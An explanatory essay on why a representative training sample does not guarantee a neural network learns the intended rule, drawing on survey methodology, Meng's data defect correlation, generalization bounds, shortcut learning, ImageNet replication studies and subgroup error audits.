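# Why representative training data does not guarantee intended learned behavior

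## What makes a sample representative?

Neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition and all large language models, learn from examples. Nobody can collect every input that a network will receive in use, so developers train it on some of them and hope that these can stand in for the rest. Survey researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, drawing conclusions about a country from the answers of a few thousand people. Survey methodology explains in detail when such conclusions are sound and how they go wrong. How much of what a network learns can we predict from that explanation?

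Suppose a team trains a network to tell cows from camels using 10,000 photographs, half of each animal. In 95 percent of the cow photographs the cow stands on grass, and in 95 percent of the camel photographs the camel stands on sand. If the photographs people later give the classifier have the same proportions, the training sample is representative by the usual standards of a survey. The network may have learned to recognize humps and long necks, or it may have learned to tell sand from grass. The training photographs are the same in either case, so showing that they are representative does not establish which one the network learned.

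### From population to sample

A survey's *target population* is everything the researchers want to draw conclusions about. For a model, this is all the inputs it will receive in use. A complete list of the target population rarely exists, so researchers draw their sample from a *sampling frame*, such as a voter register or a web crawl. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) treats a social media platform as the frame of any study that collects posts from it, even when the researchers can download every post. *Coverage error* occurs when the frame omits part of the target population or includes things outside it. A larger sample reduces *sampling error*, the chance difference between a sample's result and the result for the whole frame, but it does not reduce coverage error, which exists before anyone draws a sample.

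Statisticians disagreed for decades about how to choose a sample from the frame. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the dispute to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer presented representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute. Some members thought it dangerous to replace observation with calculation. Kiaer tried both picking people by an arbitrary mechanical rule, such as the first letter of the surname, and using census figures to pick districts that matched the country's industries and geography. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman helped establish random selection over deliberate matching. He also shifted the word "representative" from the sample to the method, so a representative method could still produce a lopsided sample.

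In *probability sampling*, every member of the frame has a known chance of selection, and the chances need not be equal. If member *i* had the chance πᵢ, the researcher gives its answer yᵢ the weight 1/πᵢ and estimates the average as Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ). Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) call these design weights in *balance*, a paper on software for correcting skewed samples. Suppose a researcher has a frame of 10,000 cow photographs, 9,500 on grass and 500 on sand, and draws 100 of each to check a finished classifier. The classifier gets 98 of the grass photographs and 40 of the sand photographs right, so its raw accuracy is 69 percent. But each sampled grass photograph represents 95 photographs in the frame, and each sampled sand photograph only 5, so the weighted estimate for the whole frame is 95.1 percent.

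One famous bad sample is the American magazine *Literary Digest*'s poll on the 1936 presidential election. The magazine mailed about 10 million ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. Its final count (reproduced on the site History Matters) was 1,293,669 votes for Alfred Landon and 972,897 for Franklin Roosevelt. The editors stressed that they had not weighted or adjusted anything. Roosevelt won the election with 61 percent of the vote. Most of the magazine's addresses had come from telephone directories and car registrations, but the target population was everyone who voted. The textbook *Bit by Bit* uses the poll to explain this kind of mismatch, called coverage error.

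Coverage was probably the smaller source of error, though. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reanalyzed a May 1937 Gallup poll that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. Owners of cars or telephones, taken together, favored Roosevelt. His share of the two-party vote was 62.5 percent in the election, an estimated 56.6 percent among everyone on the mailing list, and 42.9 percent among those who replied. On these figures, the list accounts for 5.9 points of the error, and *nonresponse error*, which arises because the people who answer differ from those who do not, accounts for the other 13.7.

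The exact split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people who remembered getting a ballot, and Lusinchi had to base the correction for nonrespondents on the respondents. An earlier rough calculation by the political scientist Peverill Squire, using the same Gallup poll, attributed 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Both analyses imply that the *Digest* would have named the right winner if everyone had replied. Receiving 2.4 million replies did not prevent the error, and an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows exactly how a slight correlation between replying and opinion can cancel the benefit of a large sample.

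### Miniature and coverage

Statisticians have used "representative sample" in several senses. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six of them in papers from 1979 and 1980, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies their list to machine learning. Sometimes the phrase is praise with no supporting argument. The 2022 paper cites the documentation of a 2021 dataset built from Wikipedia, which calls the dataset "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Sometimes the phrase is a placeholder, followed by a description of the sampling method, which is the use Kruskal and Mosteller recommended. It can also mean a typical or ideal specimen, like the single photograph in a field guide. Or it can mean the absence of selective forces, so that nothing made some members of the population more likely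 than others to end up in the sample.

The remaining two senses matter most for training data. A *miniature sample* gives each group the same share it has in the population. A *coverage sample* includes every relevant kind of case, whatever its share. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare a miniature sample to a model train set and a coverage sample to Noah's Ark.

A sample that matches the population's proportions differs from one chosen to cover every kind of case when some kinds are rare. Suppose that camels in snow make up one photograph in 10,000. A proportional sample of 10,000 photographs would contain one of them, and a random sample of that size would contain none about 37 percent of the time. A coverage sample of the same size might contain 200. That would give a network more examples to learn from, but anyone who used the sample to estimate how common these photographs are would overestimate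 by a factor of 200.

Both properties can be measured. For a miniature, the natural measure is the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's, such as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose measures of diversity, including the entropy −Σ sₖ log sₖ, where sₖ is the share of group *k* in the sample. If cows stand on grass 95 percent of the time and on sand 5 percent of the time, a perfect miniature has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. An evenly split sample reaches 1 bit, the maximum for two groups, but gets the population's proportions badly wrong.

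Both also depend on which groups someone chooses. A collection can cover each animal on each kind of ground and still contain no photograph taken at night. As Chasalow and Levy point out, a sample cannot match on everything at once, because it would have to reproduce every combination of variables as well as each variable alone. When researchers tried to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, they could do so for only one attribute at a time, because dividing the pictures by both race and gender left too few in each group.

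Dataset builders mostly use "representative" to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at one track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They found that 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to a miniature, with some papers possibly counted under both. Of 32 papers from ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in the same year, 27 appealed to coverage and 10 to a miniature. Readers who know the word from opinion polls will therefore often misunderstand it.

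### Total survey error

Survey methodologists use a framework called *total survey error* to classify the ways an estimate can go wrong as problems of representation or measurement. Representation concerns who or what is in the data, and includes coverage, sampling and nonresponse. Measurement concerns whether the recorded answer captures what the researchers meant. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) applies both categories to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, called its *label*. The table below uses the paper's definitions and illustrates them with the cow and camel classifier.

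| Source of error | In a survey | In a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The register omits some residents or lists people who have moved away | The web crawl misses whole regions, or brings in drawings and toys |
| Sampling | The people selected differ by chance from the rest of the register | The 10,000 photographs differ by chance from the rest of the crawl |
| Nonresponse | Selected people refuse or cannot be reached | Links fail, owners withhold pictures, annotators skip hard ones |
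| Validity | The question does not fit the concept | The instructions do not settle whether a llama counts as a camel |
| Measurement in the narrow sense | People misremember or misreport | An annotator takes a distant cow for a camel |
| Processing | Clerks miscode answers | A script crops out the animal or attaches labels to the wrong files |

The match is less exact than the table suggests, and Puts and colleagues explain one reason with an old example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A machine makes bolts, which are packed in boxes of 100. The owner can ask how many bolts in one box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average, including future ones. Producers of official statistics mostly ask the first kind of question, while developers of a classifier ask the second, because most of the photographs it will classify do not exist yet. For them, even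 an entire web crawl is only a sample. If the process that produced the crawl differs from the process that will produce the inputs in use, drawing a perfectly random sample from the crawl does not remove that difference.

Puts and colleagues argue that a label is a measurement, with errors like any other, and reject the common practice of calling labels the "ground truth". Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare labeling to filling in a web questionnaire, where the layout of the form is known to affect the answers. They cite an experiment in which Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language on either one screen or two. Annotators who used two screens marked more tweets as hateful or offensive, and models trained on their labels did better on several metrics. This difference would not have shown up in any sampling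 statistic. Eckman and colleagues also note that pollsters want to know what share of a population holds an opinion, while developers want patterns that predict labels for new items.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) further divide the error in a label into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. A camel half hidden by a dune is hard for everyone to label. An annotator who mistakes humped zebu cattle for camels will do so every time, while a tired annotator will make occasional mistakes. They found evidence of all these components in a dataset where several people had judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, they accept that the true label itself may differ between annotators.

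It is tempting to think that accidental errors cancel out. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that in general they do not. For inputs of a given kind *x*, a model that learns from faulty labels learns

P(label "camel" | x) = P(camel | x) + P(cow with label "camel" | x) − P(camel with label "cow" | x).

If annotators mislabel 10 percent of cows and 10 percent of camels at random, and 80 percent of distant silhouettes are camels, then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of those silhouettes will be labeled "camel". A larger collection will only estimate the 74 percent more precisely. Gruber and colleagues give a similar condition for nonresponse. Dropping the photographs that annotators skip is harmless only if, among photographs with the same features, they skip cows and camels equally often.

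According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), the mechanisms that produce errors in a predictive model's training data should resemble those at work where the model will operate. An ordinary poll has no equivalent requirement. If farmers will send in blurred pictures of cows from old phones, sharp studio photographs may well be worse training data, even though they measure the cows more accurately.

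### How a network learns from the sample

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for color and brightness. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. A deep network has many layers. The last layer outputs, for instance, the probability that the picture shows a camel. Before training, the parameters are random, so the outputs are useless.

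The *loss* measures how far an answer is from the label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, which comes to 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training software computes the average loss over a small batch of examples, and then the gradient, which is how fast that average would change with each parameter. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

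θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Developers run this procedure, called *gradient descent*, for thousands or millions of steps. Very different parameter settings can have equally low loss.

Developers often take a network already trained on a larger, more general collection and continue training it on their own examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. A fine-tuned classifier has two training sets, so questions about frames and coverage apply to both, and the developers may know little about the first set.

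Developers test whether the network can handle new photographs by keeping back some of the examples as a *held-out test set*, which they never use to adjust the parameters. A network that had merely memorized its training photographs would do badly on this set. But the test set is usually a random part of the same collection, so it shares the frame and any flaws in it. Puts and colleagues conclude that a good score confirms only that the network has learned relations present in that collection, which may not hold elsewhere.

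A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can extract and use, such as a hump, the length of a neck, or the amount of green along the bottom edge. The *intended rule* is the relation between input and output that the developers want the model to use, which in the example is to identify the animal by its body. A *shortcut* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended rule, such as the ground under the animal. The loss depends only on the network's answer and the label, so a correct answer based on sand lowers it as much as an equally confident correct answer based on a hump. A network that used only the ground would classify about 95 percent of the held-out photographs correctly, but it would misclassify every cow on a beach as a camel.

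## What does a representative sample guarantee about a trained model?

Testing a finished classifier on new photographs is a kind of survey, with the photographs as respondents and the classifier's correct and incorrect labels as the answers. Part of the theory of survey error therefore applies exactly, starting with the identity that Meng (2018) derived in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* for the error of any sample average, whether or not the sample is random.

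### The error of a sample average

Take a population of N people, of whom n answer a poll. Let Gⱼ be the answer that person *j* would give, say 1 for a vote for Donald Trump and 0 for anything else. Let Rⱼ be 1 if the poll recorded that answer and 0 if it did not. The sample average is the sum of the recorded answers divided by their number, ΣRⱼGⱼ / ΣRⱼ. Dividing top and bottom by N turns both sums into averages over the whole population:

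sample average = mean(RG) / mean(R)

The mean of R is the fraction of the population in the sample, f = n/N. Subtracting the population average, mean(G), gives

error = [mean(RG) − mean(R) × mean(G)] / f

The bracket is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). After cancelling, this leaves

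error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It measures how strongly a person's presence in the sample goes together with the person's answer.

Ten voters are enough to check the formula. Five support Trump, but only four of the ten reply, and three of those four support him, so the poll shows 75 percent support instead of 50. Here ρ is 0.41, √(0.6/0.4) is 1.22 and σ is 0.5, and their product is the error of 0.25. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however people came to be in the sample, as long as the recorded answers are true.

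Random sampling makes ρ zero only on average, with a mean square of 1/(N − 1). Putting that into the identity gives a mean squared error of about (1 − f)σ²/n, which barely depends on the population size. This is why a random sample of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. When people's habits determine ρ instead of chance, nothing makes ρ shrink as N grows. The error is then √(N − 1) × ρ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, and it grows with the population.

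### The 2016 election polls

Meng roughly guessed that the polls in the last weeks before the 2016 US presidential election together reached up to 1 percent of the 231.6 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He estimated the correlation ρ from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, by comparing the stated preferences of 35,829 respondents whose names appeared in the voting records with each state's official result. For Trump's supporters, ρ centered on about −0.005.

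With f = 0.01, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points against Trump. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. A pollster who treated them as random would report a margin of error below 0.07 points instead of the appropriate 5 points. If half the population supports Trump, this error requires only that 0.95 percent of his supporters respond, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else.

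The pooled poll is hypothetical, and the correlation comes from one survey's raw answers, before pollsters' usual adjustments. But the state results support the mechanism. If ρ is the same in every state, the error relative to a random sample's standard error should grow with the square root of turnout, which gives a slope of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The slope should be zero if people respond at random. Meng found slopes of 0.44 for Trump's share (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Hillary Clinton's (standard error 0.16).

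ρ could be determined only once the election result was known. Everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the sample alone contains no direct information about how its members differ from the people who are missing.

### From answers to a model's mistakes

Now let Gⱼ be a trained classifier's loss on photograph *j*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The population average of G is the classifier's *risk*, and the sample average is its error rate on the test set. The identity gives the difference between them, where ρ is now the correlation between whether a photograph is in the test set and whether the classifier gets it wrong.

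Suppose the population consists of 10 million photographs of cows and camels, and the classifier gets 90 percent of them right. The developers test it on 10,000 photographs that volunteers chose to upload. People tend to upload clear pictures, so suppose the correlation ρ between being uploaded and being misclassified is −0.005. The measured error rate is then too low by 0.005 × √999 × 0.3, or 4.7 points, and the developers report an accuracy of 94.7 percent. A random sample of about 40 photographs would, on average, give an equally accurate estimate.

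If they draw the 10,000 at random instead, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003. The usual 95 percent margin is twice that, so a measured accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of ±0.6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. The calculation doesn't include anything about the network, so the margin is the same whether the classifier has a thousand parameters or a trillion, and whether it relies on humps or sand.

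### When the test set is not random

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that in many domains developers will never have such a random sample of images. Nobody has a list of all the images a model might receive. Dataset builders usually choose a set of classes and fill each one from search engines or their own cameras, a method survey researchers call quota sampling. Pictures that nobody put online can't enter the dataset through a search engine. Pollsters can partly correct such a sample by comparing it with a census, but there is no census of images.

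Goldman and Tsotsos apply Meng's formula to model accuracy and find that, if nothing is known about the correlation ρ, the worst-case error does not shrink as the test set grows. If they assume ρ is 0.1, the test set must contain half the population before the typical error falls to 5 percentage points. With 10²⁰ possible images, that means collecting 5 × 10¹⁹. They conclude that held-out test sets have little statistical foundation and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions.

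Their description of how people collect images is convincing, and they can point to classifiers trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures, that did much worse on new test sets built by the same procedure. Their calculation is weaker because it uses a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists conventionally call small but nobody measured for images. That value is also impossible for a small sample. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves quote a limit of n/(N − n) on the average of ρ², which keeps ρ to about 0.000003 for a billion images out of 10²⁰. Within that limit, the test result could be wrong by a lot or by almost nothing. The argument therefore shows that a collected test set comes with no guarantee, but not that the measured accuracy is far off.

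Random samples are also easier to get than the number of possible images suggests. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays from one hospital in one year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. A company that logs the photographs its users submit could similarly draw 10,000 of last month's at random and pay people to label them. This would give a sound estimate for last month's photographs, and the company would have to assume that the photographs change little only when applying the estimate to next month's.

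Goldman and Tsotsos limit the argument to domains where someone must prove that failures are extremely rare, which is where it is strongest. To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier fails on fewer than one image in 100 million, developers would need to test it on about 300 million random images without a failure. At that precision, even a very slight bias in how the images were selected would invalidate the result.

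### Why training accuracy is not an estimate of risk

Accuracy on the training photographs is not as good a measure as accuracy on a test set, even if the training photographs are a random sample, because training used them to choose the model. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains the difference through exchangeability. For a model fixed in advance, a photograph in the sample is interchangeable with a future one. This no longer holds once training has adjusted the model to the sample, since a different photograph in the sample might have led to a different model.

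Seldin's example is a classifier that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the training sample consists of n random draws, and the learner may choose any assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and the classifier's predictions for them are no better than chance, so its risk is at least 1/4.

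Meng's identity traces the error to ρ, the correlation between being in the sample (R = 1) and being misclassified. Suppose exactly half the students are in the sample, and the classifier makes no mistakes on them but is wrong about half of the others. Then ρ is −0.58. The sample was perfectly random with respect to birthdays, but training created the correlation afterwards by removing the mistakes on the sampled students.

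A milder form of this problem can affect test sets. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that developers who revise a model after each test score are also using the test data to select it, and that popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. Strictly, the margin of 0.6 points holds only for a model that the developers chose before they saw any test results.

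### A guarantee for every model at once

Training error can still be informative if it is close to the risk for every model that training might have chosen. Suppose there are M candidates, all fixed before anyone sees the data. For a single candidate *h* with a loss between 0 and 1, let L_S(h) be its average loss on a random sample of size n and L(h) its risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, states that

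P(|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The probability that at least one of the M candidates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2M e^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the *uniform convergence* bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

For 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The figure for one model is larger than the earlier 0.6 because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible accuracy. Searching through a million models instead of testing one only about doubles the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in a textbook treatment of this theorem.

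*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the standard term *ε-representative* for a sample on which the loss of every model in a class is within ε of its risk. This sense of "representative" differs from those survey researchers use, and it depends on the models as well as the population. A sample can match the population's proportions of cows, camels, grass and sand and still not be ε-representative for a class of models rich enough to memorize it.

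When a sample is ε-representative, the model with the lowest training loss has a risk at most 2ε above that of the best model in the class. That best model may still be bad, and the bound covers only average loss. The class may contain both a sand detector and a hump detector, and the bound applies equally to each.

### Networks that fit random labels

For a neural network, the number of candidates is enormous. One of the image classifiers discussed below has 1,649,402 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, ln M is about 37 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the bound is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, although the gap between two error rates can never exceed 100. Refined versions of the bound count the different ways a class of models can label a sample, but Hardt and Recht note that the usual one also becomes useless once the parameters outnumber the examples. Researchers could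 still hope that training reaches only a much smaller class of networks.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can fit its training set perfectly without generalizing. They replaced every label in the training set of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a random one. A classifier with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78 percent on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network and training procedure also reached 100 percent on the training set, but 85.75 percent on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

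A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the class of models and the number of examples must hold for random labels as well as true ones. Since the gap for random labels was 90 points, no such bound can guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested *regularization*, techniques meant to keep a network from fitting noise. Turning off the two techniques they varied lowered this network's test accuracy on the true labels only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent, so those two could not be the main explanation for the smaller gap.

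One response to the experiment was to count only the networks that gradient descent returns when the labels are real. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases in which even this fails. They kept only trained models with a test error below some small ε, yet the best uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error for this set was still more than 1 − ε. A bound this large requires the set to contain models that do well on the population but get almost everything wrong on the given sample. The result does not cover every kind of training, and uniform convergence may still work when developers use explicit regularization, according to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021).

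Weighting the candidates works better than counting them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treats a network as a computer program of finite length and gives each possible model h a probability P(h) that doesn't depend on the data. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(h)). If short files get high probabilities, this term is small for a network that compresses into a short file.

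Many other researchers suspect that gradient descent tends to find simple models among those that fit the data. This has been proven for linear models in one sense of "simple", since gradient descent started from zero finds the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects an individual model's simplicity with low risk, and that what counts as simple depends on how the model is described. The classical guarantee comes from limiting the class of models, and it would also hold for a small class of complicated ones. In their view, there is still no full explanation of why networks that could have memorized the training data perform well.

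This dispute does not affect the held-out test set, because the developers are testing one finished model, so M = 1. The margin of error holds whether or not anyone can explain why the model does well.

### What remains open after a full census

A random test sample therefore establishes only a finished model's average loss on the population from which the sample came, to within a known margin, and not how well the model does on small groups. A model can be 90 percent accurate overall and still fail on every member of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, provided it gets 90.9 percent of the rest right. A test set of 10,000 would contain about 100 members of this group, so developers who thought to look at them separately could measure the model's accuracy on the group, with a margin of up to 10 points. For a group as rare as the camels in snow, they would have too few examples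 to measure accuracy.

The guarantee also does not extend to other populations. Seldin mentions a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy could change dramatically although both are in English. The same can happen when only the proportions of different kinds of examples change. The earlier classifier scored 69 percent on equal numbers of grass and sand photographs but an estimated 95.1 percent on the whole collection.

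Suppose the developers collected every photograph in the population, with correct labels. Then f = 1, so the factor √((1 − f)/f) is zero and so is the error, whatever the value of ρ. Even training accuracy would equal accuracy on the population, because no photographs would be left out. The developers could also calculate the accuracy exactly for any group they chose.

If 5 percent of the animals in a population stand on the "wrong" kind of ground, a census would expose a classifier that looked only at the ground, because it would misclassify those animals. But in a region where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that uses the ground and one that uses the animal's body give the same answer to every photograph in the census. Their losses are equal on every photograph, so any average, breakdown by group or other statistic based on those losses is the same for both.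 The difference between the classifiers affects no answer while the population stays as it is, but it will matter if a farmer takes the cows to a beach.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make this argument for language models in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, where it holds even with infinite data. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, on strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s are equal, and no *a* comes after a *b*. A prompt such as *abaa* breaks the second rule and never occurs in the population, so what a model writes after it doesn't affect the average loss. A model could still follow the first rule by continuing the prompt until the numbers are equal.

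The plainly trained model did so for 43.7 percent of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra loss term that rewarded one for following the first rule on these prompts and the other for breaking it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at widely different rates, so the difference could not have been detected from the test loss. The experiment does not show how much ordinary training runs would differ, because two of the models received special training.

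Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for prompts that are very rare rather than impossible. For a known kind of text source, a perfect model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Another model can have an average loss arbitrarily close to the perfect model's and still give the wrong answer when the prompt is long enough.

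## When do coverage and counts predict performance?

Developers often want to know how accurate a model will be on new pictures, which groups it will serve worst and which facts it will recall. They can largely answer these questions from the make-up of the training data, though it may not show whether a classifier recognizes camels by their humps or by the sand around them, which is a harder question. One famous failure to generalize turned out to be largely a sampling mistake.

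### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure. They collected Flickr photos uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who clicked on every picture that showed a given class, such as "goldfish". At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*. A high selection frequency means that people find the picture easy to recognize. To make the new set a miniature of the original, Recht and colleagues drew ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, matching the selection frequencies of the originals.

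Classifiers did much worse on the new pictures, with drops of 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. With 10,000 pictures, the 95 percent margin is at most one point, so chance could not explain this. Another suspect was the habit of tuning models on the same test set for years. If that were the cause, newer models should have gained little on the new pictures, but Recht and colleagues found

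new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

in percentage points. A model with 60 percent on the old test set would get about 46 percent on the new one, and a model with 80 percent would get about 69, so the better model loses less.

The remaining explanation for the drop in accuracy was the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr pool. On pictures that at least 70 percent of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points below that on the original test set. On the ten most often selected pictures in each class, it was 2.1 points above the original, compared with 11.8 points below on the matched set. All three sets contained correctly labeled pictures from the same source, yet accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how the researchers chose the pictures.

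Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching, which they explain with two piles of coins. One holds trick coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the trick coins with the fair coins that landed heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. On the next ten flips, those fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

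Ten workers' clicks give only a noisy estimate of how often people would select a picture. The Flickr pool contained many confusing pictures, while ImageNet's builders had already removed most such pictures from their own collection. So when seven of ten workers selected a picture, a new one was more likely than an old one to be a confusing picture that scored high by chance. In a simplified version of the problem, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has ImageNet's true selection frequencies and the rest has Flickr's, where n is the number of workers per picture and α and β describe the Flickr pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, only 71 percent of the matched set has ImageNet's frequencies.

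Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each picture again. In the 2019 measurements, average selection frequency had been 71 percent for the originals and 73 percent for the replication. The new figures were 85.2 and 80.7 percent, so the replication was harder. Reweighting the new pictures to match the originals on the new measurements cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. Ratings from 40 workers still contain some noise, and a statistical model that accounts for it reduced the gap to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. About 8 of the nearly 12 points therefore came from how the pictures were selected.

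The remaining gap could come from differences between workers, changes in how people judge the classes, a real difference between the collections, or tuning on the old test set. The correction also weakened the evidence against such tuning, because it lowered the slope from 1.11 to 1.01 (±0.09).

This strongly supports the survey view. A slight selection error that was correlated with the outcome produced a large error in measured accuracy, as we would expect from Meng's identity. But selection frequency only measures how people rated a picture, not what in the picture confuses a network. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that the new pictures hardest for the models were not significantly harder for people.

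### How many examples does a group need?

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. In two face datasets that researchers often used at the time, about 80 and 86 percent of the people were lighter-skinned.

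Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. A large 2019 audit of face-matching programs by the US standards agency NIST found that many confused East Asian faces with one another far more often than white faces, but some programs developed in Asia did not. These findings fit the idea that programs perform worse on groups with few training examples, but they don't prove it, because the companies kept their training data secret and may have changed other things between audits.

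Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turned the idea into a formula. If a training set has n examples, of which n_g come from group *g*, they model the group's risk as

risk of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term is error that only examples from the group can reduce. The second is error that examples from any group can reduce, and δ_g is the error that remains with unlimited data. The exponents p and q set how fast the error falls as examples are added. If the groups don't matter for the task, σ_g is zero and only the total number of examples affects the error. τ_g is zero if examples from other groups don't help.

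The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of examples. Let γ_g be the group's share of the population. Average risk is lowest when moving one example from one group to another no longer changes it, which happens when each group's share of the training set is proportional to

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose 10 percent of the photographs a classifier will receive are taken at night, and the developers can afford 10,000 training photographs. We can leave out the other two terms because they don't depend on how the training set is divided between night and day. If p = 1 and σ² = 100 for both groups, the night and day shares should be proportional to √0.1 and √0.9, so night photographs should make up 25 percent of the training set.

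| Training photographs | Error at night | Error by day | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 night, 9,000 day (miniature) | 10.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2,500 night, 7,500 day (best average) | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 5,000 night, 5,000 day (equal) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The miniature does no better on average than an equal split, and its error on night photographs is five times as high. Even developers who care only about average error should collect a larger share of night photographs than the population contains. With p = 0.5, which is closer to what Rolf and colleagues measured for one image task, the best share of night photographs is about 19 percent.

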